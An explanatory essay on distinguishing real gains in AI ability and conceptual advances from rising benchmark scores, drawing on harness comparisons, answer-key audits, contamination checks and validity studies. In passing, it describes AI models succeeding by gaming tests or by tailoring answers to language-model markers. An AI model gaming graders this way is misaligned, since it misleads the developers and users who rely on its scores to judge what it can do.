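# How to tell conceptual progress in AI from gains on benchmarks

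## Three different claims about progress in AI

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as labeling photographs or solving puzzles, with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Scores on many benchmarks have climbed steeply since the early 2010s, but people disagree about what this means. A higher score may show that machines have gained an ability or that researchers have found a new way to build them, or it may show very little beyond the score itself.

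In early 2017, the writer Sarah Constantin published two essays about progress in AI on her blog, srconstantin. The year before, AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players, and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had become the field's leading method. In the first essay, published on 28 January, she asked whether deep learning had pushed scores above their earlier trends. She found that it clearly had in image and speech recognition, and less clearly elsewhere. In the second, published on 21 February, she asked whether larger versions of existing systems would reach human-level general intelligence. She thought they would not, and expected that it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

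To explain what she meant by a breakthrough, Constantin listed major and minor advances. The major ones were neural networks (1957) and backpropagation, which trains a network by sending its errors back through the layers and adjusting each connection. The minor ones were particular network designs: LSTMs (1997), which carry information along a sequence such as a sentence; convolutional networks (1998), which pick out the same pattern wherever it appears in an image; and neural Turing machines (2016), which add a memory that the network can read and write. She gave no rule for classifying new cases. Some of the dates are also uncertain. Constantin first dated backpropagation to 1986, then corrected herself to 1974. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, credits it to a series of people working from about 1970 to 1982, and traces convolutional networks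 to a 1979 paper.

Constantin gave scores and ideas an essay each. Public discussion tends to run them together, and adds a claim about ability. So people cite a rising score for three different things:

- The system performs better on this test, under these conditions.
- The system has the competence that gives the test its name: it can do that kind of task reliably across a range of conditions, including ones that nobody has tested.
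- The field has made a conceptual advance, meaning a new idea about how to build or train AI systems, as opposed to more computing power, more data or finer tuning of known methods.

Each claim needs its own evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes performance from competence in statistical terms. A score accurately describes the result of one test as long as the sampling, scoring and arithmetic are correct. Using it to predict anything else requires checking it against fresh cases of the kind being predicted. Neither check can reveal a new idea, so finding one requires examining how the builders made the system.

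### Each claim can hold without the others

Chess is a case of better performance and nothing more. Constantin's chart of engine ratings shows a jump in 2008, which she attributed to faster hardware. The engine, Rybka 2.3.1, searched through trees of possible moves, a method decades old. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argued that gains from brute-force search bring machines no closer to competence in chess. Such a program cannot explain why a type of move is good, and it can teach a pupil only by playing against them. Whether Brooks is right depends on which abilities competence in chess includes. Engines have long been able to win games, but even those with high ratings lacked the ability to explain and teach, so a claim of competence needs to specify the ability.

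The language model GPT-3 shows a gain in ability with hardly any new idea behind it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave it 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They gave it new tasks purely as text, with an instruction and a few worked examples but no further training. Scaling up greatly improved its performance on these tasks. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3 kept the architecture of its predecessor GPT-2 apart from a change in attention patterns, and GPT-2 had already shown that one model might handle several tasks without retraining. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 still struggled on some datasets, and that its training on web text made the results on others hard to interpret.

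GPT-3's scores rose along with its ability, but a model can also have an ability and still score poorly on a test of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person is mistaken about a fact. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the highest probability to the right answer.

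A new idea can arrive with a mediocre score. In 2015, most chess engines judged positions with formulas that experts had written by hand. Matthew Lai's *Giraffe* (2015) described an engine that learned to judge positions by deep reinforcement learning. It played at the level of an International Master, far below the best engines; Constantin gave its rating as 2412 Elo points, about where engines had stood in the late 1990s. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a leading engine, added a neural network for judging positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported an advantage of more than 80 Elo points over the handwritten formulas, a margin at which the stronger side takes about 61% of the points. Stockfish's network came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, rather than directly from Giraffe, and Lai himself cited an earlier neural chess engine. Still, Giraffe's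 rating in 2015 was a poor guide to how useful learned evaluation would be by 2020.

### What goes into a score

Nobody can test a system on every input it might meet, so a benchmark tests it on a sample. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmarks as proxies for performance in the world. Results on a benchmark can differ from that performance for many reasons.

A model is always tested inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools, manages its memory and sets the number of attempts. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the harness can affect a model's score in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used the puzzle benchmark ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.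 When the researchers presented the puzzles as images, OpenAI's model o3 solved 5.6% of them. When they also let the same model write and run Python code, it solved 29.2%.

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. ConceptARC's puzzles have been public since 2023, so Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues could not rule out contamination for recent models and generated 1,600 new puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026).

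A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes one system from another. Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then added a correction noting that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains in the raw score must shrink as systems approach it. Using a logarithmic scale for the error rate, she found roughly steady improvement from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

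### From performance to competence

Even a clean score doesn't show what else the system can do. Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, included generalizing from a single performance among the errors he listed in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (September 2017), which MIT Technology Review published in an adapted version. He wrote that people constantly judge one another's general ability this way. A visitor who asks a stranger for directions in a foreign city and gets a confident, sensible reply assumes that the stranger also knows how to pay on the bus. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether one can eat it, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce the caption but couldn't answer any of those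 questions. Readers who heard about the caption assumed that the software knew everything a person who wrote it would know.

The Frisbee example has dated, since current models answer such questions easily. The reasoning behind it has held up better, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states it formally. For a concept such as the haiku, X is the set of all strings of text relevant to it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each string in X as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. This set is small because people misunderstand concepts in consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a short list of questions S, which the paper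 calls a keystone set, to test whether a person understands the concept. Any f in F_h that agrees with f* on S must be f* itself, so a person who answers every question in S correctly must understand the concept.

The proof holds only for members of F_h. If a model can misread a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong f. Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined, the models failed 40% of the tasks that called for writing an example and 40% of those that called for editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether a given example fitted the concept (a reported failure rate of 0.55, where 1 stands for guessing). These were models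 of the GPT-4o generation, so the rates are no guide to present systems. The argument about exams does not depend on the exact rates, though, and it means that a model's pass on an exam designed for people needs separate support before anyone reads it as understanding.

Beger and colleagues found that accuracy can either overstate or understate a model's grasp of the intended rule. They asked o3 and two other models to write down the rule behind each puzzle as well as the answer, and compared these rules with ones that people had given. With the grids in text form, o3 slightly outscored people, 75.6% to 73%. However, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. One puzzle called for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the least frequent values, sorted them by the arbitrary code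 numbers that stood for colours, and picked the second smallest, which happened to be right. When the grids were shown as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The comparison with people is rough, because people saw images throughout and about a fifth of their rules were too unclear to classify. A written rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases that the team examined.

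The distinction between competence and performance is much older than Brooks's essay. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces it to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 used competence to mean the underlying capacity and performance to mean its expression on one occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that makes the distinction usable for machines. Under this definition, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026) explains that the definition also excludes coincidence, meaning success through memorised answers or by gaming the test, and it therefore excludes Claude's sorted colour codes.

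Brooks sets a stricter standard than this, requiring the machine to do everything that a person capable of the same feat could do. That is a fair reply to people who infer such broad ability from a single feat, but it is hard to test. A claim about a stated range of conditions is easier to settle. His January 2026 complaint about humanoid robots fits this narrower form. He wrote that they dance and somersault on hard floors after training for exactly those floors, but cannot find their way through a cluttered house they have never entered, which a four-year-old can do.

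### Two meanings of "conceptual"

The phrase "conceptual progress" can also refer to systems that learn concepts, and Constantin used it in both ways. She contrasted concepts with what she called percepts, which are clusters of data points that resemble one another by some measure. Images that look like a stick figure form a percept. "Man" is a concept, because it still applies to images with four times as many pixels. She described one program that played the video game Breakout as having learned creatively but not conceptually. It found the clever strategy of tunnelling through the bricks, but it moved its bat in jerks and did not place it where the ball was going to land.

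She linked the two meanings because she doubted that machines would learn concepts before researchers understood what concepts are, but the two are separate questions. On the new puzzles of Mondorf and colleagues, the best of the openly available models they tested got 63.48% of the test grids right, but no model solved all ten grids of a puzzle more than 24% of the time. Inside the models, puzzles were grouped more by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concepts such as inside and outside. These results are evidence about what the models have learned, so they belong under competence. They would be the same evidence whether the models' makers had used old methods or new ones, so they don't show whether researchers have made a conceptual advance.

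### What turns on the difference

Forecasts depend on what caused past gains. If a score has risen for ten years because developers bought more computing power each year, a forecaster can look at budgets and chip production and extend the trend with some confidence. If the rise came from two or three ideas, the trend gives little reason to expect another rise, because that would depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

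Brooks put deep learning in that class. He wrote in 2017 that its success took thirty years of work and was "an isolated event". Similar events might follow, he wrote, but no law governs how often they happen. In his 2015 essay he recalled that many researchers during those thirty years were sure backpropagation had no future.

This point has two qualifications. First, advances on the scale of Constantin's minor ones may come often enough to average out, so a trend could depend on new ideas and still be smooth. Second, an idea may be published years before it affects any benchmark score. On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers on it already existed. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the paper that made them possible, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits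 he had no idea that it would be language models.

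## Checking that a higher score is a real gain in ability

Forecasting from past gains, or looking for their causes, is useful only if the gains are real. A score can rise because testers changed the conditions, because the test contains faulty questions, because a model saw the answers in training, or because the system got better at something other than the ability the test is named for. The checks below are ordered roughly by how much work they take. A careful reader can do the early ones using only published results, while the later ones require new test items, dozens of models or many hours of experts' time.

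### The same test under the same conditions

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of a test, with the same items, scoring rule, harness, number of attempts and limit on reasoning. Companies often put these details in footnotes or table headings, so checking them mostly means reading those.

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) includes a typical mismatched comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that gives partial credit. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings. Fable's average over all 122 tasks could fall anywhere in a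 range 7.4 points wide, depending on its results on the missing nine, and that range is wider than the reported lead. Scoring both models on the 113 shared tasks would remove that uncertainty.

Harnesses can change scores much more. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A system's score depends on how its action count compares with that baseline, so a system that finishes only after long trial and error scores poorly.

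ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model, tested in September 2026 with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes between moves. With it, Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, which are separate from the ones anyone can play online. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

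These two scores also came from different settings for how much Astra reasons before acting. The 62.7% came from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from "high". At maximum, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, a difference of 36 points. At high, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, a difference of 45 points. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

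It is a mistake to compare a new model's score from a generous harness with an old model's score from a strict one. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes how this happened with Astra. News coverage, including TNW's own at launch, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol had played in the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI also changed the score it reported. Its draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning, while the published post gave 99.99%, close to the best score from the six settings that ARC Prize ran.

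People disagree about whether to count the harness as part of the system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for counting it. It reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and its products run them that way. With both features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as much output. On this view, the standard harness partly tests how well a model copes with losing its memory. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning arguably allows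 a fairer comparison with them.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize, replying to OpenAI, said official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that every model faces the same conditions. ARC Prize thinks that a future system with general intelligence should manage in the standard harness. A good harness can also raise an older model's score. According to TNW, Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If so, a near-perfect score in a custom harness doesn't show that Astra is the better model.

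Which side is right depends on the claim. A company choosing a product wants to know what the assembled system can do, and there the harness belongs in the score. Someone asking whether the model itself has improved has to hold the harness fixed. For Astra and Sol, the available scores allow a rough version of both comparisons:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning and uses compaction |
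|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8%; 13.3% on public games | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The right-hand column is the weaker comparison, because Sol played the public games while Astra played the semi-private ones, and because OpenAI ran Sol's test itself. Still, Astra leads by a wide margin in both columns, so the gain does not depend on the harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, on the semi-private games.

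Claims that a model matches humans need the same care. OpenAI's launch post quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, because it beat the human baseline for actions on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's account, Astra achieved this with the Provider Adapter, so the result supports a claim about Astra together with OpenAI's context management, on games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

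### Faulty items

A score also depends on the answer key. To check the key, auditors have people who know the subject solve a sample of items from scratch, then compare their answers with it. Where software does the marking, as in programming tests, auditors also check whether it accepts correct solutions written in a different way. The best place to look for errors is among the items that strong systems keep failing, since a question with a wrong key looks just like a hard one.

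On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. A system has to change a project's code to fix a reported fault, and the benchmark then runs tests on the result. Human reviewers had already screened the problems, which is why the name includes "Verified". The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

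That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to check the problems that were hardest for models. Even so, a system that solved every problem correctly might score from about 84% to 100%, depending on whether its solutions took the form that the tests accept. A rise from 80% to 88% could mean that a model writes better code, or that it has learned which solutions these particular tests accept. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

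In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. The new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43.

Faults in a test can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. If the answer key is wrong, a model that becomes able to solve the problem gets no credit. After the test is corrected, old and new scores come from different tests, so a newer model may score higher only because its answers were marked correctly. Rerunning the older models on the corrected items, or rescoring their saved answers, allows a fair comparison.

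### Fresh items of the same kind

With the conditions matched and the key correct, a model may still have seen the questions. The most direct check is to write new items by the same procedure as the old ones and run the same models on both sets. Suppose that an older model scores a₁ on the original items and b₁ on the fresh ones, and a newer model scores a₂ and b₂. The share of the gain that survives is then

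(b₂ − b₁) / (a₂ − a₁).

A value near 1 means that the improvement carries over fully to the fresh items, even if both models score lower on them. A value near 0 means that the newer model improved only on questions it could have seen.

Whether a gain is real needs to be checked separately from whether the scores themselves are accurate, as the classic case of ImageNet shows. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 categories, and by 2019 researchers had tuned their classifiers against the same test photographs for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old photographs went with slightly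 more than a point on the new ones. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder, rather than to years of reusing the test. So the old scores overstated how well the classifiers would do on new images, but the gains were real.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 failed such a check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the model on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems added after that date. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain such a sharp break at one date, which suggests that the model remembered the older problems.

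Contamination still occurs in newer models. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of its problems during training. This finding doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores. To measure that, researchers need to test the models on new, comparable problems.

Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, tried to make memorising impossible with a benchmark of 19 question templates about office work with files, spreadsheets and databases. Software fills each template with random values 30 times and also changes the files, so no model should get exactly the same test twice. He ran 35 model configurations, most of them eight times. Newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors, although conventional benchmarks generally ranked the newer models higher.

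This is suggestive, but it can't be attributed to contamination alone, because Roig's items were new and also tested different work from the usual benchmarks. A model could have made a real gain in mathematics and none in handling spreadsheets. A cleaner design would compare scores on the original questions with scores on versions whose wording and numbers were varied at random. Kamiwaza also sells AI to the kind of businesses its benchmark is meant to advise. Most of the models tested were open ones that have since been overtaken.

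If training included thousands of questions from the same template, a model may have learned the template, and testing it on random variants with new numbers won't reveal that. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) raises this problem for SWE-bench, where developers may choose training examples that closely resemble the test. It also describes how OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and how OpenAI and Epoch kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but an outsider cannot tell from the score, which is a good reason to prefer tests whose items no developer has held.

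### Whether the score tracks the named ability

A test with sound, fresh items may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists have long studied it, because they too measure qualities that nobody can observe directly. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking it by comparing results across tests. If two tests both measure reasoning, people who do well on one should do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. If a third test measures something else, its results should agree less closely with those of the first two, which is called discriminant validity.

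Applied to AI, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose several tests that share a name, such as reasoning, and several with a different name, such as knowledge.
2. Run the same models on all of them, and rank the models on each test.
3. For every pair of tests, compute how well the rankings agree. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.
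4. Average the correlations between tests with the same name. A high average means that the tests converge.
5. Average the correlations between tests with different names. If this average is clearly lower, the tests also discriminate.

For example, if two tests rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the tests have a correlation of 0.9. If reasoning tests correlate with each other at 0.9 and with knowledge tests at 0.4, there is some support for calling them reasoning tests. If both figures are 0.9, all the tests rank the models similarly, but there is no evidence that the reasoning tests measure reasoning in particular.

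In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, leaving 48. Benchmarks labelled as measuring the same capability ranked the models in similar ways, as they should. But they mostly failed the second test, which was to rank the models differently from benchmarks of other capabilities. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, and only summarisation benchmarks were distinct from the rest.

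The researchers then analyzed answers to individual questions, using a model from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted it once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different things, the version with separate abilities should better predict answers not used in the fitting. For reasoning and knowledge, the improvement was only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. For pairs of reasoning benchmarks it was 0.016, so separating reasoning from knowledge helped no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another.

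Campbell and Fiske also warned that tests may agree because they use the same method. Desai and colleagues found this among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. They sorted the benchmarks into three formats and found that sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a name, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Benchmarks marked by another language model agreed especially closely. A model that learned to give answers that such markers score highly could therefore do better on several tests with different names.

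The approach can also catch a single mislabelled test. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. When Desai and colleagues compared rankings, BBQ's accuracy score agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model's BBQ score may therefore improve because it reads more carefully, even if its biases haven't changed. OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, easily passed the same check.

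These results may not apply to tests such as ARC-AGI-3, in which a model acts many times, because the benchmarks all used single questions and answers. The researchers also did not account for a general ability that lifts every score. If such an ability exists, reasoning and knowledge could be distinct and still rise together, as height and vocabulary do in growing children. The main findings held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

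Many benchmarks are published without these checks. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that only 53.4% of them came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Branford and Kraft add that more than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured, or on none. Without a definition, it is hard to say what would count as a failure. Two reasoning tests that disagree might both be sound if their makers meant different things by reasoning.

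In his own study, from August 2026, Zhu asked whether tests of paid work, which matter to companies deciding what to buy, measure anything that academic tests miss. He took twelve benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models under uniform conditions. Four were "economic", including GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work. His main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve.

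Zhu began with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests. The first factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of total variation across the twelve tests. The second accounted for 0.91, less than random data of the same size could produce. By the rule he had fixed in advance, the economic tests had no factor of their own.

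A second analysis gave evidence for the opposite conclusion. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average explained about 77% of the variation and three factors explained about 81%, so something beyond general strength helps to predict economic scores. But the three factors improved predictions of the academic benchmarks too, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work. The advantage also disappeared when Zhu switched from linear methods to decision-tree methods.

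A higher GDPval score is thus good evidence that a model has improved in general, but weak evidence that it has improved at professional work in particular. Zhu also found that models' release dates account for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. This is a further reason for caution, because two unrelated abilities would still correlate if developers improved both every few months. Comparing models from the same period removes most of that effect. When Zhu tried to remove it statistically, the dominant factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models he could not rule out that the true drop was zero.

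### Work outside the test

Correlations between tests can't show that any of them predicts how a model does at work, so the last check is to look for the gain in actual work. An easier version is to look at how a new model does on tests its maker didn't feature. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3, for example, didn't come with gains on every other test. TNW reported that when Artificial Analysis ran Astra, the model's rate of false answers on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, but it did worse than its predecessor at banking support, scientific programming and reading long documents.

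A fuller check is to give systems real work and have qualified people judge the results. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends using judgements that people already make about one another. It gives the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. Other candidates are a best-paper award at a scientific conference, publication in a law review and a short-story competition. The standards in these settings existed before the systems did and were not written by AI developers.

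Kirgis and colleagues did something similar for research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had the papers' original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

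This is a partial failure of the last check. Agents that can do all the engineering for a study have a real and valuable ability, as one would expect from their high scores on coding tests. But those tests don't measure the rest of the work, such as choosing which experiments would settle the question and knowing when the evidence is good enough. However, there are only two cases, the judges had spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have appeared since. A larger study could mix work by people and agents without telling the judges which was which.

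Real work takes a long time to judge, and failures can be hard to interpret. An agent may fail at a project because it reasons badly, because it loses track of its files or because nobody gave it the right password. Epoch AI argues that narrower tests are still useful because they can show which part of a task goes wrong. In one such test, its staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product and asked models to find the step in the manual where each piece first appears. The best models scored about 40%. An employer couldn't use that result to decide whether to buy a system, but it points to a weakness in handling images that might explain failures elsewhere.

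### Are benchmark gains empty?

Branford and Kraft write that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack evidence of validity. They argue that companies profit from exaggerated scores, and that many prominent benchmarks only persuade the public that machines are becoming like people and shut outsiders out of the discussion. They cite Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

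Criticisms of individual benchmarks are often right, but they don't justify dismissing benchmark gains in general. A missing validation study means only that nobody has checked whether the test is valid. Where people have checked, they have confirmed much of what the scores indicated. The ImageNet classifiers kept their order on new photographs. In Zhu's data, every pair of the twelve benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. If scores came mostly from tricks aimed at one test at a time, we would expect little correlation between tests of science questions, command-line work and customer service. Astra also kept its lead over Sol when ARC Prize used its own harness on games outside the public set.

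Critics reply that scores on public benchmarks could correlate without any general ability behind them. Companies that tune their models for one famous benchmark usually tune them for all the famous ones, and a well-funded company can do this better than a small one. Tuning is a less convincing explanation for gains on items that no developer has seen, so results on fresh and private tests are stronger evidence in this dispute than any number of correlations between public ones.

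Contaminated benchmarks may still show which of two models is better while giving a badly wrong figure for how fast models are improving. Zhu built a price index for AI from benchmark scores. When he removed the benchmarks that others had flagged for contamination, the ranking of models barely changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

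## Measuring whether progress has jumped or followed its trend

How fast a field seems to be moving depends on the scale of the graph. Constantin claimed that image recognition was slowing down, then corrected herself because the same ImageNet results, plotted on a logarithmic scale, showed steady improvement with a jump in 2012.

The winning entries in the yearly ImageNet competition show how much the choice of scale matters. Each program named up to five objects per photograph, and made an error if none matched the label. The organisers published the winners' error rates up to 2014 in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and the 2015 winners published theirs in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. The last three columns are calculated from those rates.

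| Year | Winning error rate | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous rate | Photographs per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28.0 |

In percentage points, progress peaked in 2012 and then slowed. As a share of the remaining errors, which is what a logarithmic scale shows, it stayed fast and sped up a little. In photographs per error, it accelerated, with increases of about 2 in 2013, 6 in 2014 and 13 in 2015.

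For some purposes, one of these scales is clearly right. A person who corrects wrong labels by hand saves work in proportion to the percentage-point fall in the error rate. Someone who leaves the program running until its first mistake cares about the number of photographs per error. But "skill at recognising images" has no natural unit, so there is no general answer to whether progress in it slowed after 2012.

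The logarithmic column also suggests a different description of 2012 from Constantin's. Progress looks more like a bend, where a slow trend gives way to a fast one, than a jump, where progress returns to its old pace after a single large step. The 36% cut in 2012 was far larger than the 9% cut of the year before, but the cuts in 2014 and 2015 were larger still.

### Sizing a jump in years of progress

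The research group AI Impacts compares jumps in very different technologies by dividing each sudden improvement by the amount the measure used to improve in a year. The result is the number of years the jump would have taken at the earlier rate, so a jump in the length of bridges can be compared with one in the power of explosives.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends. Ten events each brought more progress than a century of the earlier trend would have, and five more brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. Grace called these 15 discontinuities "robust" because she judged them to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too irregular for that to be remarkable. Grace's group was looking for abrupt progress, so these counts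 probably overstate how common it is in technology generally.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump. Explosives are rated by how much TNT would do the same job, and over about a thousand years the rating had risen from around 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons were rated at around 4,500. If the earlier trend was linear, the rating rose by 0.0015 a year, and the jump equals about three million years of progress. If the trend was exponential, with the rating doubling every 500 years, the jump equals about 5,600 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 500, but both are clearly large enough to count as a jump.

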